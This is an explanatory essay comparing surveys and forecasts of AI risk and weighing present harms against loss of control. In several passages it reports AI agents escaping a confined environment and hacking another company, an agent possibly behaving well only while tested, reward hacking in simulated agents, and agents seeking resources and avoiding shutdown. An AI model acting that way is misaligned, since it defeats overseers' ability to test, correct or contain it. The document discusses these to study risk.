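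This study also counts a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if no one dies, so the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. If each life were valued at $1 million, a million deaths would be equivalent to $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. The researchers first set that threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year.

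Mitigation also changes the ranking. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics and by about two-fifths for power centralization. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) then ranked above misalignment. However, only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, and each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic" measures would be. A large drop could mean that a risk is easy to reduce, or just that the initial estimate was higher.

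The study's headline ranking uses average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, which gives a different order. False information is in the top five by this measure and misalignment is not, even though misalignment has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information's 12.8%. An average treats every step on the scale as equal, so a risk that is certain to be "severe" (4) scores the same as one that is equally likely to be "substantial" (3), with fewer than 100 deaths, or catastrophic (5), with over a million. The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide than the average for someone whose main aim is to prevent the worst outcomes.

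### Why over-reliance ranks both 8th and 20th

When experts chose up to three AI risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Over-reliance came 8th on this list but 20th of the 24 risks by severity. All 272 experts could choose any risk as a top concern, but they rated severity only for risks in their own field, so at most 111 rated the severity of over-reliance.

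Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference. Experts may choose risks outside their field because they hear about them often, or they may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture.

The second explanation is plausible for over-reliance. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, defines over-reliance broadly, including emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties as well as following wrong answers. The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and damage to privacy, but has no category for loneliness or lost skills. An expert worried about many teenagers confiding in chatbots could choose over-reliance as a top concern but would struggle to express that worry on the scale.

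A low rank for severity also doesn't make over-reliance harmless. Even with mitigation, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Smaller harms also count, such as the frontal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which killed 14 people and would be "substantial" on the study's scale.

### The most exposed are not the most responsible

The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They saw AI users and people affected by AI decisions as the most exposed, rating both groups highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk on a five-point scale. But they usually gave affected people only minimal or moderate responsibility.

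This division is normal in other industries. Airline passengers are exposed to crashes, but engineers and regulators have to prevent them. Saeri and colleagues argue that aviation manages this with binding standards and liability, while similar rules for AI are new or missing. Without them, a company has too little reason to prevent harm to others. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear 5%. The benefit to society is ten times the cost, but the developer would lose $5 million by adopting the measure. If the law made the developer pay for at least 10% of the harm, it would at least break even.

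Not all the experts agreed that developers should bear most of the responsibility. One compared AI to a knife, arguing that if manufacturers were held responsible for stabbings, they would make blunt knives, which would be useless to everyone else. The comparison fits deliberate misuse better than over-reliance, since a user who trusts a confidently worded wrong answer means no harm and may have no practical way to check it.

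The ratings also combine three questions into a single responsibility score: who should act, who has the skills to act and who contributes to the harm. The answers can differ, so the score doesn't show who should do what. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic AI may be best placed to notice that its doctors follow wrong suggestions, but only the developer can change the model.

### How far to trust the panel

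The experts specialize in AI risks, and some volunteered for the study, so they may be more worried than other people who know AI well. They also rated the risks they work on, which they may consider especially important. About 79% were from North America or Europe. None had to show a record of accurate forecasting, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

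The researchers describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose test that would count 2% and 20% as consistent. The study is more useful for showing which risks specialists take seriously than for its exact probabilities.

### The worries AI researchers name first

A much larger survey had different results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses responses from 4,260 people who had written papers on AI or its uses. It sorts 3,718 answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories, some of which appear below.

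| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Overuse, including over-reliance | 3.3% |
| Uncritical use, including blind trust | 3.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize that only 3% named existential risk, and present this as a corrective to the attention it gets in AI safety research. But they counted worries about keeping AI under human control separately. Together the two categories cover up to 7.4% of answers, or fewer if some answers were in both, since one answer could belong to as many as three categories. Overuse and uncritical use together cover up to 6.3%, so researchers mentioned misplaced reliance about as often as loss of control.

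The researchers in this survey named human misuse far more often than loss of control, with malicious use and incorrect use together accounting for up to 20.5% of answers. Splitting worries into narrow categories makes each look small, but that doesn't fully explain the difference.

The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, although the paper is dated March 2026. Researchers might answer differently today, because the survey predates the AI agents that now complete two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. About 4% of the 99,516 people invited gave usable answers, and they may not be typical.

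Half of the researchers thought it was inevitable that AI would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as the ability to match people at most mental tasks. Only about 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable.

The form of the question also affects the answers. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms, they most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Only 4.0% had named privacy in the open question. A list can remind people of a problem they consider important but wouldn't have thought of first, and this one let them choose several.

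Members of the British public put the same three harms at the top in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. They disagreed with the researchers much more about benefits. Among the public, 36% said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers.

### An earlier survey that asked for probabilities

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. A separate group estimated the chance of this happening specifically because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

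Those answers are inconsistent. Failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that failure can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The more specific question may have given researchers a vivid story to imagine. Answers can also easily double when people have little evidence to base them on.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize Grace's survey on other grounds. They argue that asking AI researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides their uncertainty and the variety of their concerns. They also note that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

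The first objection has some merit, since someone who designs image-recognition software has no obvious advantage in predicting human extinction. But asking people for their main worry can't replace asking them to estimate probabilities, because it only shows which risk they think of first. A researcher who names job losses could think the chance of extinction is 0.01% or 20%.

### Forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public

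The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects forecasts in repeated waves from AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have made unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

One question was about the chance that, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

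| Group | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 70% |
| AI experts | 62% |
| General public | 35% |

The public was much less likely than the experts to expect a disaster of this size. Experts and superforecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and less often from transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The high rank of infrastructure errors is an exception to the usual focus on human misuse. It also links large disasters to reliability, because even a small error rate could cause one if an AI system ran a power grid.

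These forecasts make the Delphi estimates look high. The panel's experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by 62% puts the chance of one by 2031 at about 16%. This is lower than the 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues' experts gave for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, although 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. The comparison is rough because the Delphi study also counted damage to privacy and democracy, but it suggests that the choice of experts and the definition of harm can affect estimates more than the severity of the event does.

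The panel also forecast whether an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Its forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI-related catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
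|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Anyone who wants a single figure has to decide how likely each scenario is. Someone who accepted these numbers and considered the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. If they thought rapid progress had only a 10% chance, they would put it at 2.8%. People who agree about the danger of very powerful AI can still disagree about the overall risk because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

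The median expert attributed about 30% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow-progress scenario and about two-thirds in the rapid one. The second figure depends partly on what counts as an AI catastrophe, because some respondents thought AI would become so involved in everything that any catastrophe would partly be one.

### What the public fears

Many Americans tell pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, but the share varies widely with the question. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), based on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction.

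| Pollster | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Argument | AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% |

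Far fewer people expressed concern in the YouGov survey, which asked about technology, than in Quinnipiac's, which asked about AI, even though AI is a technology. One likely reason is that YouGov asked whether it "will cause" extinction, while Quinnipiac asked whether it "could potentially threaten" survival, a much weaker claim. The surveys also had different samples and dates, and Quinnipiac's followed prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised concern.

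A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post about a YouGov poll, pointed out that "concerned" can refer to how likely an outcome is or how bad it would be. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance could reasonably be very concerned, because even that chance of everyone dying is terrible. So the 73% can't be read as the share of Americans who expect AI to threaten human survival.

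When Quinnipiac made people choose in the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. A third is still a large minority, and those who chose misuse by people may also worry about AI agents.

When people rate concerns separately, the order is similar. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports how worried 403 Americans were about 16 issues in October 2025. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which all involve people using AI against others. The elimination of jobs came fourth. The suffering of AI systems came last by a wide margin, and was the only issue with an average rating below "somewhat concerned". Most of the issues in the middle were rated too closely to rank with confidence.

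People who worried about one of these issues tended to worry about the rest. The average correlation between ratings of any two issues was 0.48, and a single factor explained about half of the variation in the ratings. Much of what such surveys measure is therefore general unease about AI. Since people can rate everything as very concerning, high ratings are weak evidence of what they would give up to deal with a particular risk.

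In the YouGov survey on technology, 41% of respondents were concerned about the end of humanity, but this ranked low among their concerns. About twice as many were concerned about misinformation (84%) or personal privacy (83%). In April 2023, YouGov found that nearly half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, but more were concerned about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction.

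Liberals and conservatives have only recently divided over whether AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives (45% and 44%). In October 2025, Travis M. found no link between politics and overall concern. That result averaged 16 issues, so it could have hidden a division over extinction, or the division may have grown since.

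### How a low main worry and a high probability can fit together

The Argument's poll offers the clearest evidence that people can think a disaster is likely without treating it as a priority. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only about 2% of all voters both thought this and included it in their two most important issues. The same people answered both questions at the same time, so differences between samples or dates can't explain the gap.

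The voters may have been thinking of what the government should do this year, or of what affects their own lives. Some may have said "likely" without much thought. Others may believe that extinction is likely but that nothing they vote for would prevent it. The poll doesn't show which of these explanations are right.

A similar gap can appear among researchers even if they answer carefully. Suppose that each of 100 researchers gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of causing widespread fraud. If they all worry most about the most likely risk, none will name extinction as their main worry, though their average estimate for it is 5%. Now suppose that five researchers are certain of extinction and the other 95 think it impossible. The average is still 5%, but 5% of the researchers might name extinction. We therefore can't tell how likely the group thinks a risk is from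 the share who name it first.

The questions also covered different periods, which makes a large difference to the answers. Saeri and colleagues asked about five years, the expert panel's longest forecasts run to 2100, and the main question in Grace's survey had no deadline. A risk of 0.2% a year adds up to about 1% over five years and 14% over 75 years, so a person could give very different answers to these questions without changing their mind about the danger.

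Researchers also use words such as "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. Ezra Karger led a large forecasting tournament in 2022. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he distinguishes extinction from a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. That threshold is about 800 million deaths, roughly 800 times the Delphi study's.

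Groups can disagree widely even when they are given the same question and deadline. In Karger's tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. Some of this gap may reflect who took part. Of the tournament's experts, 42% had attended meetups of effective altruism, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider AI a major threat. But people who study a danger and find it serious may join such a movement for that reason, so the difference in attendance doesn't show which group was wrong.

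The public can be even more sensitive to wording. In a survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another. When most people have never tried to estimate a probability, the examples and answer format may largely determine their answers.

Asking people to divide a fixed budget among several risks would be a better way to learn their priorities, because they couldn't rate every risk as very important. But their answers would depend on how much they thought the money could achieve as well as on how much they feared each risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts how well particular measures would work or what they would cost, so the risk the experts ranked highest isn't necessarily the one where additional money would do the most good.

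## What is the case for dealing with present harms first?

The case for dealing with present harms first is that people already know whom AI is hurting, who is responsible and how to check whether a remedy works, but know much less about a future loss of control. The strongest version of this argument is that work on known harms is more likely to help someone, and that it builds laws and expertise that would also be useful against later dangers. This version doesn't depend on advanced AI being safe.

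### From the 2023 pause letter to today

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which argued that language models string words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter.

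Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. It blamed the harms of AI on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognize synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

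Gebru still holds this view. In an October interview on Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she complained that technology leaders advertise their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". She also accused them of lobbying for self-regulation so that courts won't hold them liable under existing laws. Goodman reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026) that President Trump and leading AI executives had signed voluntary safety standards two days before the interview.

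Other critics want to keep attention on the companies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a confined environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, Ringer (2026) argues that talk of powerful tools acting on their own lets companies avoid responsibility for what they build. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) objects that executives call their technology an existential threat but talk as if they were passive witnesses to it.

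Gebru considers the warnings of extinction overblown and attributes them to "regulatory capture", meaning companies' efforts to get rules that suit themselves. This is the weakest part of the position. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also points out that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Companies may still exploit a sincere fear when they lobby, but they didn't invent it, and their motives don't determine whether it is justified.

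One can argue for dealing with present harms first without making this accusation. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) rejects self-regulation as firmly as Gebru does, but calls for strict rules that hold companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevent future harm.

### Harms that are already happening

We can know that present harms are real without forecasting them. Besides the damage from misplaced trust, AI already contributes to discrimination, fraud and harm to children. It also helps direct weapons with little human oversight, as Jacobin's interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), emphasizes.

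In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether biased AI recommendations lead people to discriminate in hiring. They asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job candidates of different races, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. People working alone or with an unbiased AI chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the AI strongly favoured one group, people chose candidates from that group about 90% of the time. The AI and the hiring decisions weren't real, so the experiment can't show how common such discrimination is. But it suggests that an employer can't make a biased system fair just by having a person approve its choices.

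The nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 about AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. 72% had tried one, and about a third of those users, or roughly a quarter of all the teenagers surveyed, had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did. "Uncomfortable" could mean anything from an awkward joke to encouragement of self-harm, so the figure shows that bad experiences are common but not how serious they are.

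Fraud is harder to attribute to AI. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in March 2025 that Americans had lost $2.95 billion the year before to scammers posing as someone else, such as a bank or a relative. Its figure doesn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. Some individual cases clearly involved AI, though. In 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues.

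Supporters of this priority also argue from fairness. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Whittaker, president of the organization behind the messaging app Signal, points out that AI already threatens low-wage workers, disabled people and others with little power. She argues that if society acts only when a threat reaches the most privileged person in the world, it implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) similarly argues that marginalized people bear the economic costs of chatbots.

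Whittaker's argument is a good reason not to make victims of present harms wait. It doesn't show that they should come before everyone else, because a catastrophe would also kill or impoverish people with little power, who are usually least able to protect themselves.

Whether a certain harm is worse than an uncertain one also depends on the size of each and how likely the uncertain one is. Suppose one kind of fraud is sure to ruin 100,000 people next year, and another danger has a 1% chance of ruining 50 million. On average the uncertain danger ruins 500,000 people, five times as many. But if its real chance is 0.1%, the average falls to 50,000, and the fraud is worse. Someone who puts present harms first can reply that nobody knows which figure is right, whereas the victims of fraud can be counted. That is a reason to be cautious about the 1% estimate, but not to treat the danger as zero.

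### Using laws that already exist

When an AI system discriminates or deceives, courts and regulators can often hold the company that built it and whoever chose to use it responsible without a new law. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) recommend this approach instead of panic.

In May 2025 a US federal judge in California allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim that screening software from the company Workday discriminated by age. Workday denies this. The law behind the claim dates from 1967, long before any employer used such software. Workday said in a court filing that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so one flawed product could harm far more people than one biased manager.

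The same month, a judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of the chatbots. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, which compensates the family but leaves open how a court would have ruled.

Existing laws also fit the view of some researchers that AI isn't a single technology. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to translation software, chess programs and systems that predict the shapes of proteins. If she is right, it makes little sense to regulate "AI" as one thing. A regulator could instead check whether a hiring tool discriminates and whether a medical device works, as it would if neither contained AI.

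Lawsuits usually come after someone has suffered. That is tolerable for hiring software, because a court can award damages and order the company to change its product, but not for a danger that could kill millions of people. Nobody could sue if AI caused human extinction. Even in a smaller disaster, a company worth $100 billion that caused $2 trillion in damage could pay for at most 5% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful.

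Governments require the makers of some dangerous products to show in advance that the products are safe. Drug companies have to run trials before they sell a new medicine, and nuclear plants need a licence before they operate. People who want to deal with present harms first could accept similar rules for AI, and many would welcome compulsory testing of the systems companies sell today. But they would then be asking for action before anyone has been harmed, which weakens the claim that harms with identifiable victims should come first.

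### Knowing whether a remedy works

Regulators can often measure progress on present harms. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies use for discrimination in hiring, an employer should investigate if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Suppose a company's software selects 30% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants. The ratio is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6, which is below 0.8. If a new version raises the rate for Black applicants to 27%, the ratio becomes 0.9, and the company can see the improvement within one hiring season.

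Nobody can count averted catastrophes this way. If the risk of losing control of AI were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without a disaster (0.99¹⁰). If the risk were 0.1% a year, that chance would be 99%. A decade without a disaster would be likely in both cases, so it would be weak evidence that safety work had made the risk ten times smaller.

Being able to measure a harm is a real advantage, but it can also distort priorities. People who fund only what they can measure will neglect some present harms too, such as fraud, where official figures don't show the role of AI. A good score can also hide a problem. For example, software that rejected qualified applicants of every race at random would pass the four-fifths test. Researchers who work on loss of control have some intermediate measures, such as how often a model disobeys instructions in a test, but it is much less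 certain how these relate to the outcome they want to prevent.

### The record of forecasts

People have made bad predictions about AI since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Some warnings of danger have not come true either. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, such as mass-produced fake news. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

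Researchers don't agree on what they are predicting when they forecast AGI. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that they dispute the meaning of "intelligence" and "generality", as well as the scientific standing of claims about AGI. A forecast that can't be clearly right or wrong is a poor basis for spending money that could help people now.

But forecasts have also been too cautious. In the forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger led in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. OpenAI's warning about fake text now looks more premature than wrong, since anyone can produce convincing fake articles with today's models.

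The field's poor forecasting record is therefore a reason to be unsure about how AI will develop, but that uncertainty doesn't make a catastrophe unlikely. Putting present harms first also relies on a forecast from this field, namely that there will be enough time to deal with loss of control later.

Some people who hold this position also doubt that AI can do very much. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) complains that the political left mocks and ignores AI instead of preparing for it. The argument for dealing with present harms first is stronger without these doubts. Fraudsters who imitate a colleague's face and voice are dangerous because the technology works well, and this kind of harm will probably get worse as the technology improves.

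### Whether today's remedies will work later

Society may also be better prepared for a dangerous AI system if it first learns to control ordinary ones. A regulator that investigates hiring software has to recruit technical staff, get access to companies' records and win arguments in court. It would need the same staff and powers to investigate a system that might escape human control. A government that has never made an AI company hand over a document would struggle to start during an emergency.

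This learning isn't automatic. Since 2023 New York City has enforced a law that makes employers publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. In December 2025 the state's comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while his own auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Supporters of dealing with present harms first can reasonably cite this as a reason to start practising now. It also shows that institutions can spend years on a fairly simple rule without becoming good at enforcing it.

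Technical remedies may carry over less well than legal powers. Hiring software can't detect an audit, so its bias in a test is a fair guide to its bias in use. But a misaligned AI agent might recognize a test and behave well until it ended, so an auditor with ten years' experience of hiring software could confidently approve a dangerous system. Even for ordinary errors, a fix that works on one model may not work on its successor.

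The argument is therefore strongest for measures that don't depend on how a particular model works, such as a duty to report accidents, access for independent investigators and protection for employees who report problems. These would help after both a discriminatory hiring decision and an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

### Making society more resilient

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) share the critics' interest in institutions but consider AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they doubt that society will change as fast as the technology. They think the speed at which people and organizations adapt will limit AI's effects more than the progress of AI will.

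Kapoor and colleagues place views about AI on two axes: how seriously a person takes AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects on society. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, expecting superintelligence to remove the obstacles. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to stay safe. People with the opposite scores treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The three researchers want more work that takes both AI and the obstacles seriously.

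Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly may forget that clinical trials take years. Others might only point this out, but Kapoor and colleagues would also ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. This sets them apart from people who mainly want to limit the use of AI. For instance, they criticize resistance to self-driving cars because they consider the cars safer than human drivers.

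Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They called AI "normal" to reject the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species, not to suggest that its effects would be small.

Kapoor and colleagues favour managing AI risk with many kinds of defence. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is only one of them. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They want to make it central, partly because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, so careful developers alone can't keep everyone safe.

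Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital has a 10% chance of getting past the developer's safeguards and then a 50% chance of shutting down patient care, for an overall risk of 5%. Halving either number cuts the risk to 2.5%. If developers have already spent heavily on safeguards while the hospital has no offline copies of its records, making those copies is probably a much cheaper way to reduce the risk. The copies would also help in an attack that didn't use AI or an ordinary software failure.

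*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) supports this way of thinking by pointing out that the harm a model does depends on how companies deploy it, how many people use it and how it interacts with the economy and other systems. Tests of a model's abilities before release are therefore limited in how well they can predict harm. The framework also assesses a country's vulnerability and resilience.

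Others agree that resilience gets too little attention. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* observes that there are ambitious, concrete plans for building and aligning more powerful AI but little discussion of how to prepare society for it. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, most experts in a 2026 survey also called for a coordinated effort to build resilience, though their agreement doesn't show which measures would work.

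The main weakness of the position is that slow institutions delay AI's benefits more reliably than its dangers. A new diagnostic system can't help patients until a hospital approves it, but an attacker can use AI without anyone's approval. Hugging Face didn't have to adopt OpenAI's agents to be affected by them. An AI system that automated AI research would need only its own developer to adopt it, and developers have strong reasons to do so quickly.

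Kapoor and colleagues are testing how close AI agents are to doing open-ended AI research. In their first evaluations, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can easily verify success, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on long, messy tasks. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If agents start to pass, human organizations may no longer slow down the part of AI development that matters most for loss of control.

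Resilience also protects against some dangers much better than others. Backup systems and trained staff can get a hospital through a temporary cyberattack. They offer less protection against an AI system that keeps adapting to people's efforts to stop it, and none after human extinction.

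## What is the case for dealing with loss of control first?

People who want to deal with loss of control first argue that society could recover from most AI failures, but perhaps not from this one. They therefore want to start preventing it before anyone can prove that it will happen. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable and more autonomous.
2. Training doesn't reliably give AI systems the goals their developers intend.
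3. Many different goals would give an AI system reasons to gain resources and avoid correction.
4. If a very capable system did this successfully, people might never regain control.
5. Prevention therefore has to start early.

Evidence from 2026 strongly supports the first two premises and partly supports the third. The fourth is about systems that don't exist yet, so it rests mostly on reasoning.

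### The reasoning behind each step

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June that AI agents can complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks. In November, METR judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to verify.

The second premise is about how developers train these systems. They can't specify everything they care about, so they reward behaviour that usually goes with it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simulated agent that earned rewards when few tomato plants looked dry. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry plants. A system can also learn a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

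Philosophers call the third premise instrumental convergence. An AI agent that runs a company's website has reason to acquire more computing power and to avoid being switched off, because both help it keep the website running. An agent that trades shares has reason to do the same, although its goal is different.

The fourth premise separates loss of control from ordinary product failures. Tesla could update two million cars because it still controlled their software. An AI system that had gained enough money, computers or influence might be able to block the equivalent of a recall.

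The conclusion also depends on how long prevention takes. Suppose researchers need ten years to find a reliable way of controlling very capable AI, and there is a 30% chance that such AI arrives sooner. Research that started today would then have a 30% chance of finishing too late, and waiting for proof would raise that chance.

Leading AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have warned of an existential risk from AI. In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence about AI agents that had attacked another company. She called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it "might be the last one we get".

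The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and in 2021 estimated the probability that each would hold by 2070 if the earlier ones did.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem attractive to use | 40% |
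| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows into the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so lowering any one of them lowers the total in proportion. Someone who accepted his other original figures but thought power-seeking a tenth as likely would put the risk at about 0.5%.

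### A small chance of a vast loss

Even 0.5% would be far too high to ignore by the standard that the philosopher Huw Price proposes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely disregard it. Emergency doctors follow this principle when they test many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing one heart attack is much worse than doing a needless test.

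Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them, and all seven people on board died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

Price suggests that the risk from AI that could kill everyone should be no higher than the risk in commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He doesn't specify what would count as a "flight" for AI. If each release of a new model counted as one, and companies released 100 a year, the limit would be 1 in 100,000 a year. A 0.5% risk spread over 50 years is about 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times that limit.

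The principle also requires much more evidence from people who want to set the danger aside than from people who want others to take it seriously. In 2023 the journal *Nature* told people in an editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present risks. Price replies that anyone who wants to set such a large danger aside needs to be extremely sure, and that *Nature* lacked the expertise to be that sure.

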